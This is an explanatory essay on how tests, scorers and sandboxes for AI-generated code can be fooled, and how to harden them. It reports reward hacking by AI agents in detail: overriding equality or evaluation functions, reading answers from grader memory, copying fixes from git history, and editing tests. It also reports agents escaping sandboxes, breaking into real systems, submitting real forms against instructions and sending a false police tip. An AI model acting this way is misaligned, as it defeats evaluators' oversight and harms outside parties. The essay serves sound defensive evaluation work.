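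The value of d also depends on how the harness draws its inputs. Suppose the task is to decide whether two whole numbers between 1 and a million are equal. A program that always answers "no" is wrong on only one pair in a million, so it passes 500 random tests 99.95% of the time. A human tester would try an equal pair almost immediately.

If the harness never draws from some region of the input space, no number of tests will expose an error there. The original tests for the HumanEval exercise about positive numbers had this fault because they contained no decimals. Testers therefore add cases where programs often fail, such as zero, empty lists, repeated values and the largest number a machine can store. Similarly, the attack on lean-zip used altered versions of its inputs because purely random bytes almost never form a valid ZIP header.

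#### When the answer only has to be close

Many numerical programs can't match a reference answer exactly, so the harness allows a small difference. This tolerance can let wrong answers pass even when the inputs are well chosen. Gupta and Joshi mention a mathematics checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 would have this effect.

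The same problem can affect GPU kernels, the short programs that do the heavy calculation on graphics chips. A harness can test a generated kernel by comparing its output with that of a slower, trusted program on random inputs. For example, softmax is a common operation that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. For 10,000 numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, the average share is 0.0001 and the largest is usually about 0.003. If the harness accepts any difference below 0.01, a kernel that just returns 10,000 zeros will normally pass. It will also be extremely fast, so it will score well in a search for faster kernels.

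Adding more inputs of the same kind would hardly help. An input with one number equal to 20 and the rest 0 would help, because the correct output then has one share close to 1. The harness could also check that the shares add up to 1, or measure each error relative to the size of the correct value.

### A random check that catches every kind of wrong answer

Some problems have enough mathematical structure that a random check works no matter how rare the error is. Matrix multiplication is the standard example. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. If the result has a single wrong entry, comparing 500 random entries with their correct values finds it only 0.05% of the time.

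Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, found a much better method in the 1970s. Given matrices A and B and a claimed product C, the checker draws a random list r of zeros and ones and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr.

Each step multiplies a matrix by a list, which takes about a million multiplications, so the whole test takes about three million.

If C is correct, the two sides always agree. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has at least one entry that is not zero. Call it Dᵢⱼ, in row i and column j. The two sides agree only if every number in Dr is zero, and the number in position i is

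Dᵢⱼ · rⱼ + (terms that don't involve rⱼ).

Whatever the other terms add up to, rⱼ = 0 and rⱼ = 1 give different totals, so at most one total can be zero. So a wrong C passes with probability at most one half. With 20 independent lists, that probability falls to at most about one in a million, and the check still takes only 60 million multiplications. With 40 lists, if a search submits a million wrong answers, the chance that any of them passes is about one in a million.

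The formula for ordinary random tests depends on d, which the tester doesn't know and a search can make very small. Freivalds' limit of one half holds however many entries of C are wrong.

The guarantee holds only if the harness draws r after it receives C, draws it again for each submission, and uses exact arithmetic. If a search knows that r begins with two ones, it can raise the first entry of a row of C by 1 and lower the second by 1 without changing Cr. Inexact arithmetic would require a tolerance, which would again let small errors through. The test covers one product, not the program that calculated it, but a user can check every product the program returns.

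Polynomials, such as x³ − 2x + 5, allow a similar test. Two different polynomials of degree ten or less agree on at most ten inputs, so testing a single random whole number from 1 to a million exposes a wrong one at least 99.999% of the time. This works only if the submission is known to be such a polynomial, because an arbitrary program could differ from the right one on only one input. Most everyday programs have no known check like Freivalds'.

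### How hidden tests leak

Held-out tests can reveal that a program works only on the inputs used to select it. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which describes their work with AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. One problem, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an n × n grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The competition used n = 2025, for which the answer is 2,112.

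The team asked for a program that worked for every n but scored it only when n was a perfect square. The search found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares. When the team ran one of them on every n, it was optimal for only some of the non-square values. The team could detect these failures only by testing values it had not scored.

Tests stop being held out once their results guide the search, even if the inputs stay secret. For example, if a harness reports how many of 1,000 hidden yes-or-no questions were answered correctly, a submitter can change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises. This reveals the whole answer key in at most 1,001 submissions.

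A submitter can gain a lot from far fewer submissions by sending in 500 random lists of answers, flipping every answer in the lists that score below half, and then taking a majority vote on each question. Each list is only slightly better than chance on the hidden questions, but the vote gets about 71% of them right. It would get 50% on new questions, because it uses no knowledge of the subject.

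In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a defense for machine-learning competitions, where entrants had this kind of access to a leaderboard. The leaderboard shows a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. In the example, random lists typically score within about 1.6 percentage points of 50%. If the best score so far is 50% and the margin is five points, fewer than one list in a thousand will change what the submitter sees, so the submitter gets almost no information to use in the vote.

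Blum and Hardt proved that, with n hidden tests and k submissions, the error in the best reported score is at most a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

Extra submissions weaken the guarantee only slightly because k appears only inside the logarithm. But the guarantee is weak for small test sets. With 1,000 tests and a million submissions, the formula gives an error of 0.27, or 27 percentage points, before the constant is included. With a million tests instead, it gives 0.03.

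In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues describe a method that scores each candidate on a public set and a hidden set. If the two scores are within a threshold of each other, it returns the public score, which reveals very little about the hidden set. Otherwise, it returns the hidden score with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. In one experiment, the labels were random, so no candidate could really do better than 50%. Reusing an ordinary hidden set gave a reported accuracy of over 63%, while the accuracy reported by the new method stayed close to 50%.

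Both methods withhold feedback that a search could use. Evolutionary search often improves a program in small steps, and the Ladder hides any improvement smaller than its margin. It is usually simpler to let the search use one set of tests freely and keep another for a single final check. Drawing fresh random inputs for every submission removes the fixed answer key, but it doesn't make rare errors easier to find.

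#### Testing the checker on a fixed sample

Developers can make the same mistake when they evaluate a checker. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied small language models that decide whether a mathematical answer matches the correct one. They fine-tuned one of these models on labelled examples and tested it on a fixed sample of difficult cases. It recognised 62% of the correct answers, up from 49% before fine-tuning, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

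The fine-tuned checker was nevertheless a worse source of reward. A model trained with it reached a best average of 55.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for a model trained with the original checker. The model had learned to produce patterns that the fine-tuned checker wrongly accepted. Huang and colleagues later fooled checkers of this kind with empty characters and garbled text. The fixed sample contained honest attempts at an answer, so it provided little evidence about outputs that nobody would write unless a checker rewarded them.

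### Impossible scores in AlphaEvolve's experiments

Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for solutions to 67 mathematical problems. Most of the problems ask for an object, such as a function or an arrangement of points, that makes some quantity as large or small as possible. The scorer is a short program that measures this quantity. They report a "cheating phenomenon" in which the search exploited flaws in the scorer instead of finding real solutions. One cause was that the scorer checked only selected points for a condition that should hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative.

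The first problem they tried involved integrals, which measure the area under a curve. A computer often estimates an integral from the curve's height at a finite number of points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and each run eventually produced a very irregular one that made the estimate inaccurate and got an impossibly high score. The team did not return to the problem, but recommends allowing only step functions with a fixed step width and a limited height. These have simple integrals, and the same approach had improved the known bounds on several related problems.

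#### Points in almost the same place

Another problem, posed by Paul Erdős, asks whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. AlphaEvolve searched for a counterexample, a convex polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance from it. Tao (2025) explains in *math discovery at scale*, a blog post about the project, that the first scorer treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many corners in virtually the same place, so their distances from any other corner were almost identical.

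The repaired scorer divides the mismatch between distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side. If the corners are 10⁻¹² apart and the distances differ by the same amount, the original scorer gives an error of 10⁻¹², which looks negligible. The repaired scorer divides this by 10⁻²⁴ and gives a trillion. In an ordinary polygon whose shortest side is 0.1, the same mismatch gives only 10⁻¹⁰. With the repaired scorer, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner has three other corners at the same distance from it, but none in which every corner has four, so the question remained open.

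The team guarded against similar tricks in other problems. When AlphaEvolve looked for cylinders that all touch one another, it could have exploited rounding errors by using nearly parallel ones, so the scorer counted only contacts inside a box 100 units wide. For a problem about points and lines, the scorer had to check whether a point lay exactly on a line. To make this check exact, the team allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines defined by fractions. This restriction excludes some valid arrangements of points and lines, because they can't be drawn on such a grid.

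#### A straight line below the true curve

The scorer for a graph problem was wrong even though it measured every submitted graph correctly. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined in pairs by edges. The problem asks for the smallest possible share of triangles in a very large graph with a given share of edges. The answer is a known curve, so the team could recognise an impossible score. AlphaEvolve submitted 100 graphs, each of which gave one point on or above the curve. The scorer joined these points with straight lines and gave higher scores for smaller areas under the lines.

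The true curve bends upwards between its corners, so a straight line between two corners passes below it. For example, a graph with half the possible edges can have zero triangles, and one with two-thirds of the edges can have as few as 22.2% of the possible triangles. Halfway between them, the straight line gives 11.1%, but the true minimum is 11.9%. AlphaEvolve chose its graphs to cut off as much area as possible in this way and got a better score than the known optimum.

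The repair uses two facts. Removing edges can't create triangles, and increasing the share of edges by some amount raises the minimum share of triangles by at most three times that amount. The scorer therefore draws a flat line from each submitted point towards smaller shares of edges, and a line with a slope of 3 towards larger shares. The true curve can't lie above any of these lines. In the example, these lines put the limit at 22.2% at the halfway point. The true value there is 11.9%, so the limit is loose but safe, and it tightens as the search adds graphs in between. With the new scorer, AlphaEvolve's results approached the correct curve.

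#### Strict scoring and its price

The moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve described a sofa's path as a series of positions, so a scorer that looked only at those positions might have missed a piece that passed through the wall between one position and the next. Tao explains that the team counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor at all times. AlphaEvolve then found the known best sofa to within 0.02%.

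In a three-dimensional version, the strict method guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81 for AlphaEvolve's new shape, about 0.03 below the team's best estimate of 1.84. The guaranteed volume was still larger than the team's estimates for the two earlier designs, which were 1.74 and 1.77.

A strict scorer can also make a search harder. If it only counts how many cylinders touch, an arrangement that almost works scores no better than a random one. Georgiev and colleagues had more success with a score that improved gradually as the cylinders came closer to touching. In another problem, they tried a fast scorer that made rounding errors and a slower one that used exact fractions. A forgiving score can safely guide the search if final results must pass a strict check, although the search may waste time on candidates that can't pass it.

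Even an exact score for particular cases doesn't prove a general rule. In a problem about sums and products of numbers, AlphaEvolve slightly beat the expected limit for primes near a billion. After analysing the result, the team concluded that the advantage came from the numbers being relatively small and would disappear for much larger primes. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) makes the same point about its own experiments, in which mathematicians still had to prove that a pattern in a finite set of tests held in general.

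### Proving a bound for every input

Suppose that a function must not be negative anywhere between 0 and 1, and the scorer checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = −sin²(10πx)

equals zero at all 11 points, so it passes. But it falls to −1 halfway between each pair. Random points would expose this particular function at once, since it is negative almost everywhere, but they could easily miss a function with one very narrow dip.

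A bound on the function's slope limits how far it can fall between tested points. The slope of f is −10π sin(20πx), whose magnitude is at most 10π, or about 31.4. Every x is within 0.05 of a tested point, so f can fall at most 10π × 0.05, or about 1.57, below its value at that point. The scorer can therefore guarantee only that f is at least −1.57. This shows that 11 points are too few to accept f, although it doesn't prove that f is ever negative.

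More generally, if the tested points are h apart and the slope is never steeper than L, every tested value must be at least Lh/2. Adding a constant to f leaves its slope unchanged and shows how the rule treats correct functions:

| Function | True minimum | Guaranteed by 11 points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −sin²(10πx) | −1 | At least −1.57 | Rightly rejected |
| 1.2 − sin²(10πx) | 0.2 | At least −0.37 | Wrongly rejected |
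| 2 − sin²(10πx) | 1 | At least 0.43 | Rightly accepted |

The scorer can accept the second function by checking 81 evenly spaced points. The closer a correct function comes to zero, the more points the scorer needs, and if the function touches zero, this method may never succeed. The scorer also has to calculate the slope limit itself, because a search could supply one that is too small.

#### Exact arithmetic

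Computers normally store numbers as floating-point values, rounded to about 16 significant digits. Because π is rounded too, a typical program calculates f(0.1) as roughly −10⁻³² instead of zero. A test that requires exactly zero would reject that result, so programmers usually allow a small tolerance, which a search may exploit.

Exact arithmetic stores numbers as fractions of whole numbers. In floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 doesn't quite equal 0.3, but 1/10 + 2/10 is exactly 3/10. But numerators and denominators can grow very quickly. Squaring a fraction roughly doubles its number of digits, so squaring 1/999 20 times gives a denominator more than three million digits long. Fractions also can't exactly represent π or most square roots and logarithms.

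A search can avoid most of this computation by using floating-point numbers and leaving the exact calculation until the end. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) does this to find an upper limit on how quickly the work of multiplying matrices must grow with their size. Each program AlphaEvolve proposed ran for about five hours on one GPU. The researchers then rounded the best solution to fractions and recalculated everything exactly. They replaced each logarithm with a fraction slightly above or below it, whichever made the conditions harder to satisfy, so rounding errors could make the final limit slightly weaker than necessary but not false.

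#### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If x is between 0 and 1, then x² is also between 0 and 1. For x² − x + 1, these ranges give a minimum of 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 and a maximum of 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. The true values lie between 0.75 and 1, but the calculated range is wider because the calculation treats x² and x as if they could vary separately. The range is correct, but it includes 0, so it can't prove that the expression is always positive.

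Splitting the range in half solves the problem here. For x between 0 and 0.5, the lower bound is 0 − 0.5 + 1 = 0.5. For x between 0.5 and 1, it is 0.25 − 1 + 1 = 0.25. Both are positive, so two calculations prove the claim for every x between 0 and 1. The computer also rounds the lower end of each range down and the upper end up, so rounding can't exclude the true value.

*AutoNumerics-Zero* (2023) used this method to check evolved programs for calculating mathematical functions. It first used interval arithmetic to bound the slope, then calculated the largest possible error over the input range. If that error was too large to prove the desired limit, it split the range in two and tried again on each half. Once the process stopped, the limit held for every input in the range, assuming ideal arithmetic.

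Interval arithmetic can also remove the need for a slope limit. *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Multiway Cut* (2026), on methods for dividing a network into parts, had to prove that certain quantities were always positive. It used interval arithmetic, with software that accounted for rounding automatically. Sampling would have required a reliable slope limit and a separate analysis of the rounding errors.

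The main difficulty is that the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts requires ten calculations for one variable, a million for six and ten billion for ten. Dividing further only where a coarse range isn't good enough saves much of this work, but problems with many variables can still take too long. A scorer that runs out of time must treat the candidate as unproved, so it will reject some correct candidates.

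*Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) used exact fractions and intervals to check a counterexample about AdaBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many weak rules into a stronger one. The researchers repeated key parts of the calculation with a second program built on different mathematical software. The two programs shared some code and the same mathematical description of the problem, so a mistake in the description would have affected both. To make such a mistake easier to find, the researchers listed each of the 16 computer-checked statements next to the proof steps that relied on it.

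## Does separating the grader from the agent stop tampering?

Separating the grader from the agent stops the agent from editing its tests or writing its own score, as long as the sandbox works. But the submitted program can still attack the grader when the grader runs it. An agent can also copy a published solution, which even a well-protected grader will accept because it is correct. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found that a few simple restrictions cut the share of runs containing an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no loss of correct work.

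### What an agent can reach on a shared machine

The easiest harness to build puts the agent, the tests and the grader on one machine. The agent must run commands to do its task, and those commands can also read or change anything else its account can access. NIST, the US standards agency, says loopholes are an especially serious problem in tests of agents because agents can often run code and use the internet.

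| Resource | How it can lead to a false acceptance | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Test files | The agent rewrites a failing test, or writes code that works only for the tested inputs | The grader uses its own copy of the tests |
| Reference answers | The agent copies them | Keep them off the agent's machine |
| Timer | The program makes slow work look fast | Measure time outside the program's process |
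| Memory | The program finds an answer that the grader has already calculated, or replaces part of the grader | Run the program and the grader in separate processes |
| Version history | The agent finds the change that later fixed the bug | Delete the later versions |
| Score file | The agent writes a perfect score | Let only the grader write to it |
| Network | The agent looks up the solution | Block all connections, or allow only a few addresses |

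METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several of these problems in tests of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked o3 to write a fast GPU program. The program found the correct answer in the grader's memory and returned it without doing the calculation. It also switched off the command that made the timer wait for the GPU to finish, so the program seemed to take almost no time. In another run, o3 changed the comparison operator so that any answer counted as correct. For a set of programming contest problems, it replaced the function that evaluated solutions with one that always reported success.

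METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated every time. METR suggests that the rates differed because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being able to read the scoring function.

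METR also told o3 to solve one of the tasks as intended, or not to cheat. These instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. METR now checks for successful cheating and excludes it from the capability scores it reports, though it may miss some cases. For training, it suggests fixing the scoring code whenever someone finds an exploit. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark in which agents can edit the test files, found explicit cheating by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

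#### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write GPU programs. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports the company's claim that these programs ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Outside tests did not confirm this, and one user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI blamed a subtle mistake in Sakana's code and said the company should have been suspicious when two runs of its benchmark gave wildly different results.

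In a statement quoted on the notes page *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

Reusing memory can cause this kind of fault. Suppose the grader calculates the correct answer and then releases the memory that held it. The computer may give the submission that same memory for its output without clearing it. A program that does nothing then appears to return the correct answer instantly, and a search for faster programs ranks it first. The grader can prevent this by running the submission before calculating the correct answer, or by filling the output memory with junk beforehand. Sakana later said it had strengthened its evaluation code and would revise its results.

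### Handing over a finished program

In a separated design, the agent never works on the machine that grades it:

1. The harness gives the agent the task description and only the files it needs.
2. The agent works in a sandbox and saves its finished program in an output folder.
3. The harness shuts down the sandbox, including anything the agent left running, and copies the output folder to a fresh environment.
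4. The grader runs the program there on its own tests, without administrator rights or network access.
5. The grader checks the results outside that environment and writes the score where neither the agent nor its program can change it.

Shutting down the agent doesn't make its program safe, because whatever the agent put in the program will run during grading. *Steering RL Training* describes a mistake that researchers could easily make. They define the tests first, then run the model's code in the same environment, where that code can replace the function that runs the tests. The agent doesn't need access to the grader's files to do this.

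Suppose that the task is to write a Python function that adds two numbers. A simple grader loads the function, calls it with 2 and 3, and asks whether the result equals 5. But Python lets programmers define what "equals" means for a new kind of object, so the function could return an object that counts as equal to everything. A safer grader runs the function in another process and exchanges only text with it:

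```
submission's process:  receives "2 3", prints "5"
grader's process:      reads "5", compares it with the correct answer
```

A submission passed to the grader as text can't change how the grader compares it, which is why Comparator converts Lean proofs to export files. The grader should also reject any output that doesn't exactly match the expected format, since a search process can exploit a forgiving parser. Each submission also needs a fresh environment, because one program could otherwise leave something behind that affects the grading of the next.

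Speed is harder to measure from outside the program's process. Starting a process and copying its output might take 10 milliseconds, while a GPU program might need only 0.05. Making the program twice as fast would shorten the total by about 0.25%, which is too little to measure reliably. If the grader sends 10,000 different inputs at once, the program takes 500 milliseconds and the overhead becomes small by comparison. The grader should check the outputs from the timed run, because otherwise a program could do the work properly when it is checked and skip the work when it is timed.

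### Fixes left in the version history

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, consists of real bugs in open-source software. The agent receives a project as it was before the developers fixed a bug, and it succeeds if its own fix passes the benchmark's tests. These projects use Git, which stores every saved version, and setting the files back to an earlier version does not delete the later ones. Agents could therefore search the history for the developers' fix and copy it.

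Isolating the grader doesn't stop an agent from getting credit for a copied repair, because the repair is correct and should pass. The score is still misleading, since people use it to judge how well an agent can find and fix bugs without seeing the answer.

Deleting the fix completely is hard because Git keeps several records that can lead to a later version. These include branches and tags, which are names that point to particular commits, and a log of recent positions. SWE-bench's code missed some of the later history, though its maintainers believed the code hid it. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* found the same leak in two similar benchmarks, Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench. SWE-PolyBench had fixed its published environments but not the code for building them, so rebuilding them would bring the leak back. SWE-bench Multilingual had removed the extra branches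 but left tags that might expose the solution.

Superconductor, a company that runs coding agents, added a more thorough clean-up of each project's history after an agent looked up the true fix on GitHub. The clean-up removes every branch and tag except the one in use, clears the log, and deletes commits that nothing points to any more. Agents can still read the history from before the bug fix, as a programmer would. The company also blocked the web addresses of GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, because an agent with network access could otherwise download the deleted history.

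#### What sealing the history and network did to scores

Jain measured how much agents relied on these leaks in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Jain works for Cursor, which makes coding software and its own coding model, Composer. An AI auditor read 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, without knowing which had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful repairs were copies of known fixes. In 57% of all runs, the agent had found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it had searched the Git history.

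Some clues that a fix existed were less obvious. In one task, an agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019, but the installed copy of the program was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and became more inclined to search for the solution. Another agent found a website that contained both the hidden tests and the official fix.

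Jain then built a stricter harness. It replaces the project's history with a single commit before the agent starts and restores the original only for grading. It also blocks the network, except for a proxy (a program that passes on permitted requests) through which agents can download software packages. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. These are some of the results on SWE-bench Multilingual:

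| Model and effort setting | Usual harness | Stricter harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by about 15 points in the usual harness but by only six in the stricter one, so more than half of the apparent progress disappears. Composer 2.5 falls from ninth to last among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain tested. This finding is more credible because a company has little reason to invent a result that makes its own product look this bad.

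If the auditor's figure is right and 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro were copies, those copies supplied about 55 points of its score. The stricter harness lowered the score by only 14 points, so the model could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without copying. Copying may not explain the whole drop, because blocking the web also stops honest uses such as reading documentation. The drop also depends on the prompt. Jain saw more attempts to cheat after telling agents to keep working without stopping.

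SWE-bench has since removed the later history from its environments, and it cleaned them up further in early 2026. Cursor had been using copies from before the fix. Anyone comparing scores therefore needs to know which version of the environment produced them.

### Hidden, read-only and editable tests

It is often hard to tell whether a program passed its tests by cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests so that no program that follows the task description can pass. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The benchmark has 349 such tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Each task has two versions. One changes a single expected answer, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing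 one.

The agents were told to follow the description and not to modify the tests. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected answer had been changed, and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the simpler LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed answer, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests. Others redefined equality, recognised a particular test and returned the answer it required, or counted calls to the function so they could return different outputs for the same input.

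Zhong and colleagues then compared three levels of access on the SWE-bench tasks. With editable tests, agents could use all of these tricks. In the read-only setting, the harness undid any changes to the tests before grading, so editing them no longer worked. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, because the Claude models cheated mainly by editing tests. It helped less with OpenAI's models, which used a wider mix of tricks. On the original, solvable tasks, agents did about as well with read-only tests as with editable ones.

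Hiding the tests brought the pass rate on impossible tasks close to zero. But it also lowered the agents' scores on the original benchmark, because they could no longer run the tests to find their mistakes. Some tests probably also depend on details that the task description leaves out, such as the exact wording of an error message.

The near-zero rate is good evidence that hiding tests removes the opportunity to cheat in this way. It is little evidence about whether the agents would cheat by other means, because an agent that can't see a wrong test can't know which wrong answer would pass it. Grading on separate held-out tests would let agents keep using the visible ones for feedback.

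Feedback can increase cheating even when the tests stay the same. Letting agents submit several times raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. Agents that had failed without cheating had more chances to try something else.

Agents cheated less when they had a way to stop, even with the tests left in place. The option to report a faulty task and hand it to a human lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option changed Claude Opus 4.1's behaviour much less. On LiveCodeBench, a prompt to stop and explain any faulty test reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33% of the tasks.

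METR found that instructions made almost no difference to o3. METR's prompts told the model not to cheat, while the strictest prompt in *ImpossibleBench* also told it what to do instead, which may explain part of the difference in results. The tasks also differed. A stricter prompt takes little effort to add and is worth using, but its effect varies too much between models and tasks to replace restrictions on access.

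### Thaman's four restrictions

Thaman's benchmark covers the more common situation in which an honest solution exists but a shortcut is easier. It tested 13 models on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. In one task, the agent had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which took about eight commands if done honestly. In one run, o3 found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them, finishing in two commands. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script and saw that it never opened the file containing the trained model, so the agent submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

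The baseline was meant to match common practice, with checking scripts and extra files in the agent's workspace. Thaman then added four restrictions, first one at a time and then together:

| Restriction | What it does | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves the baseline unchanged | 6.5% |
| Randomised outputs | Gives each task its own file names, or a code that must appear at every step | 5.2% |
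| Step verification | Checks that the agent did each step | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | Removes files the agent doesn't need | 4.1% |
| Hardened boundaries | Moves the grader outside the sandbox, protects its files and rejects badly formatted output | 3.8% |
| All four | Combines the restrictions | 0.8% |

Of the four restrictions, hardened boundaries came closest to full separation and helped most, but on their own they left more than half of the exploits. An agent that can't change the grader can still copy an answer from a stray file or skip a step. If each restriction removed the same share of exploits whether or not the others were present, about 1.3% of runs would still contain an exploit. The actual figure was 0.8%, so the four restrictions seem to cover different kinds of exploit.

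The share of correct answers hardly changed, at 83.2% before the restrictions and 82.8% after. Some of these answers may not have been honest successes, because a run that copied the right answer could count as both correct and an exploit. Depending on how many exploits gave correct answers, honest successes made up between 76.7% and 83.2% of runs in the baseline, and between 82.0% and 82.8% with all four restrictions. The honest success rate therefore fell by at most 1.2 points, and it may have risen by up to about six points.

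Thaman identified exploits by applying fixed rules to the logs. In a manual check, 47 of 50 flagged runs contained real exploits, and none of 50 unflagged runs did. The rules could still miss a new kind of exploit, so the true rate with all four restrictions may be higher than 0.8%.

Every model also cheated more when Thaman made the tasks harder without changing the available shortcuts. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the second increase is too small to be reliable on its own. *ImpossibleBench* found the opposite pattern, in which models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of harder tasks. The two results are compatible because an agent in a complicated software project may need to understand a lot of code before it can fake a repair, whereas Thaman's shortcuts stayed equally easy as the honest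 work grew.

Keeping the grader's criteria secret may make agents more likely to cheat. Thaman linked two to seven steps into chains, with each step using the results of the one before. Exploits became much more common when a chain reached its fifth step, the first whose result the agent couldn't check. Thaman thinks agents turn to shortcuts when they can't tell whether their work is good enough. Chains of much simpler tasks showed a similar trend at lower rates, so chain length may explain part of the increase.

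### Faulty sandboxes and live websites

Thaman's agents had no network access. Network access is often the hardest resource to control, because web research needs it and many programming tasks need to download packages. Even a narrow connection carries some risk. *Your AIs don't do what you want* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped through an unknown flaw in a package proxy and reached the benchmark's solutions on another company's servers. Jain's stricter harness also uses a package proxy. Installing all the packages before the agent starts would remove the need for one.

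A sandbox can also fail because someone sets it up wrongly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security exercises where the task was to break into practice targets. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found the three incidents in a review of more than 141,000 runs, so failures this rare would be easy to miss in a short trial.

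Anthropic at first blamed operational errors rather than the models' alignment, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test*. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged both problems. The company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. The models had also been willing to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task, and may have explained away evidence that the systems were real. The prompt's statement that they had no internet access had made this easier.

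Anthropic now advises testing partners to block the internet by default and to verify this before every evaluation. It also advises them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, and to confirm that each exercise is solvable, because agents often look for another way to finish a broken task. It recommends that the prompt tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that it can't. Anthropic's review of its own sandboxes found no escapes, but found configuration mistakes that models had used without compromising any outside system.

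Similar mistakes affect training, where a model can learn to rely on them. In spring 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems including exploitable rewards, broken tasks and configuration mistakes, and let those back into use only after repairs.

In October the company reported a wider set of problems on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) divides them into four kinds:

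- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms
- getting around a fee or access token to reach data
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a web tool

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. In most of them, Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a research model that submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. It also sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about a homicide. The police system marked the tip as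 spam, and Anthropic did not discover it for more than two months.

A separate grader would not have prevented any of this, since the harm happened outside the test. A practice copy of a website protects the real one only if the agent can't reach the real one. Limits inside a web tool are also weaker than having no connection, as the link-shortening case shows. Anthropic had restricted the length of web addresses to block certain attacks, but a short link can lead to an address of any length.

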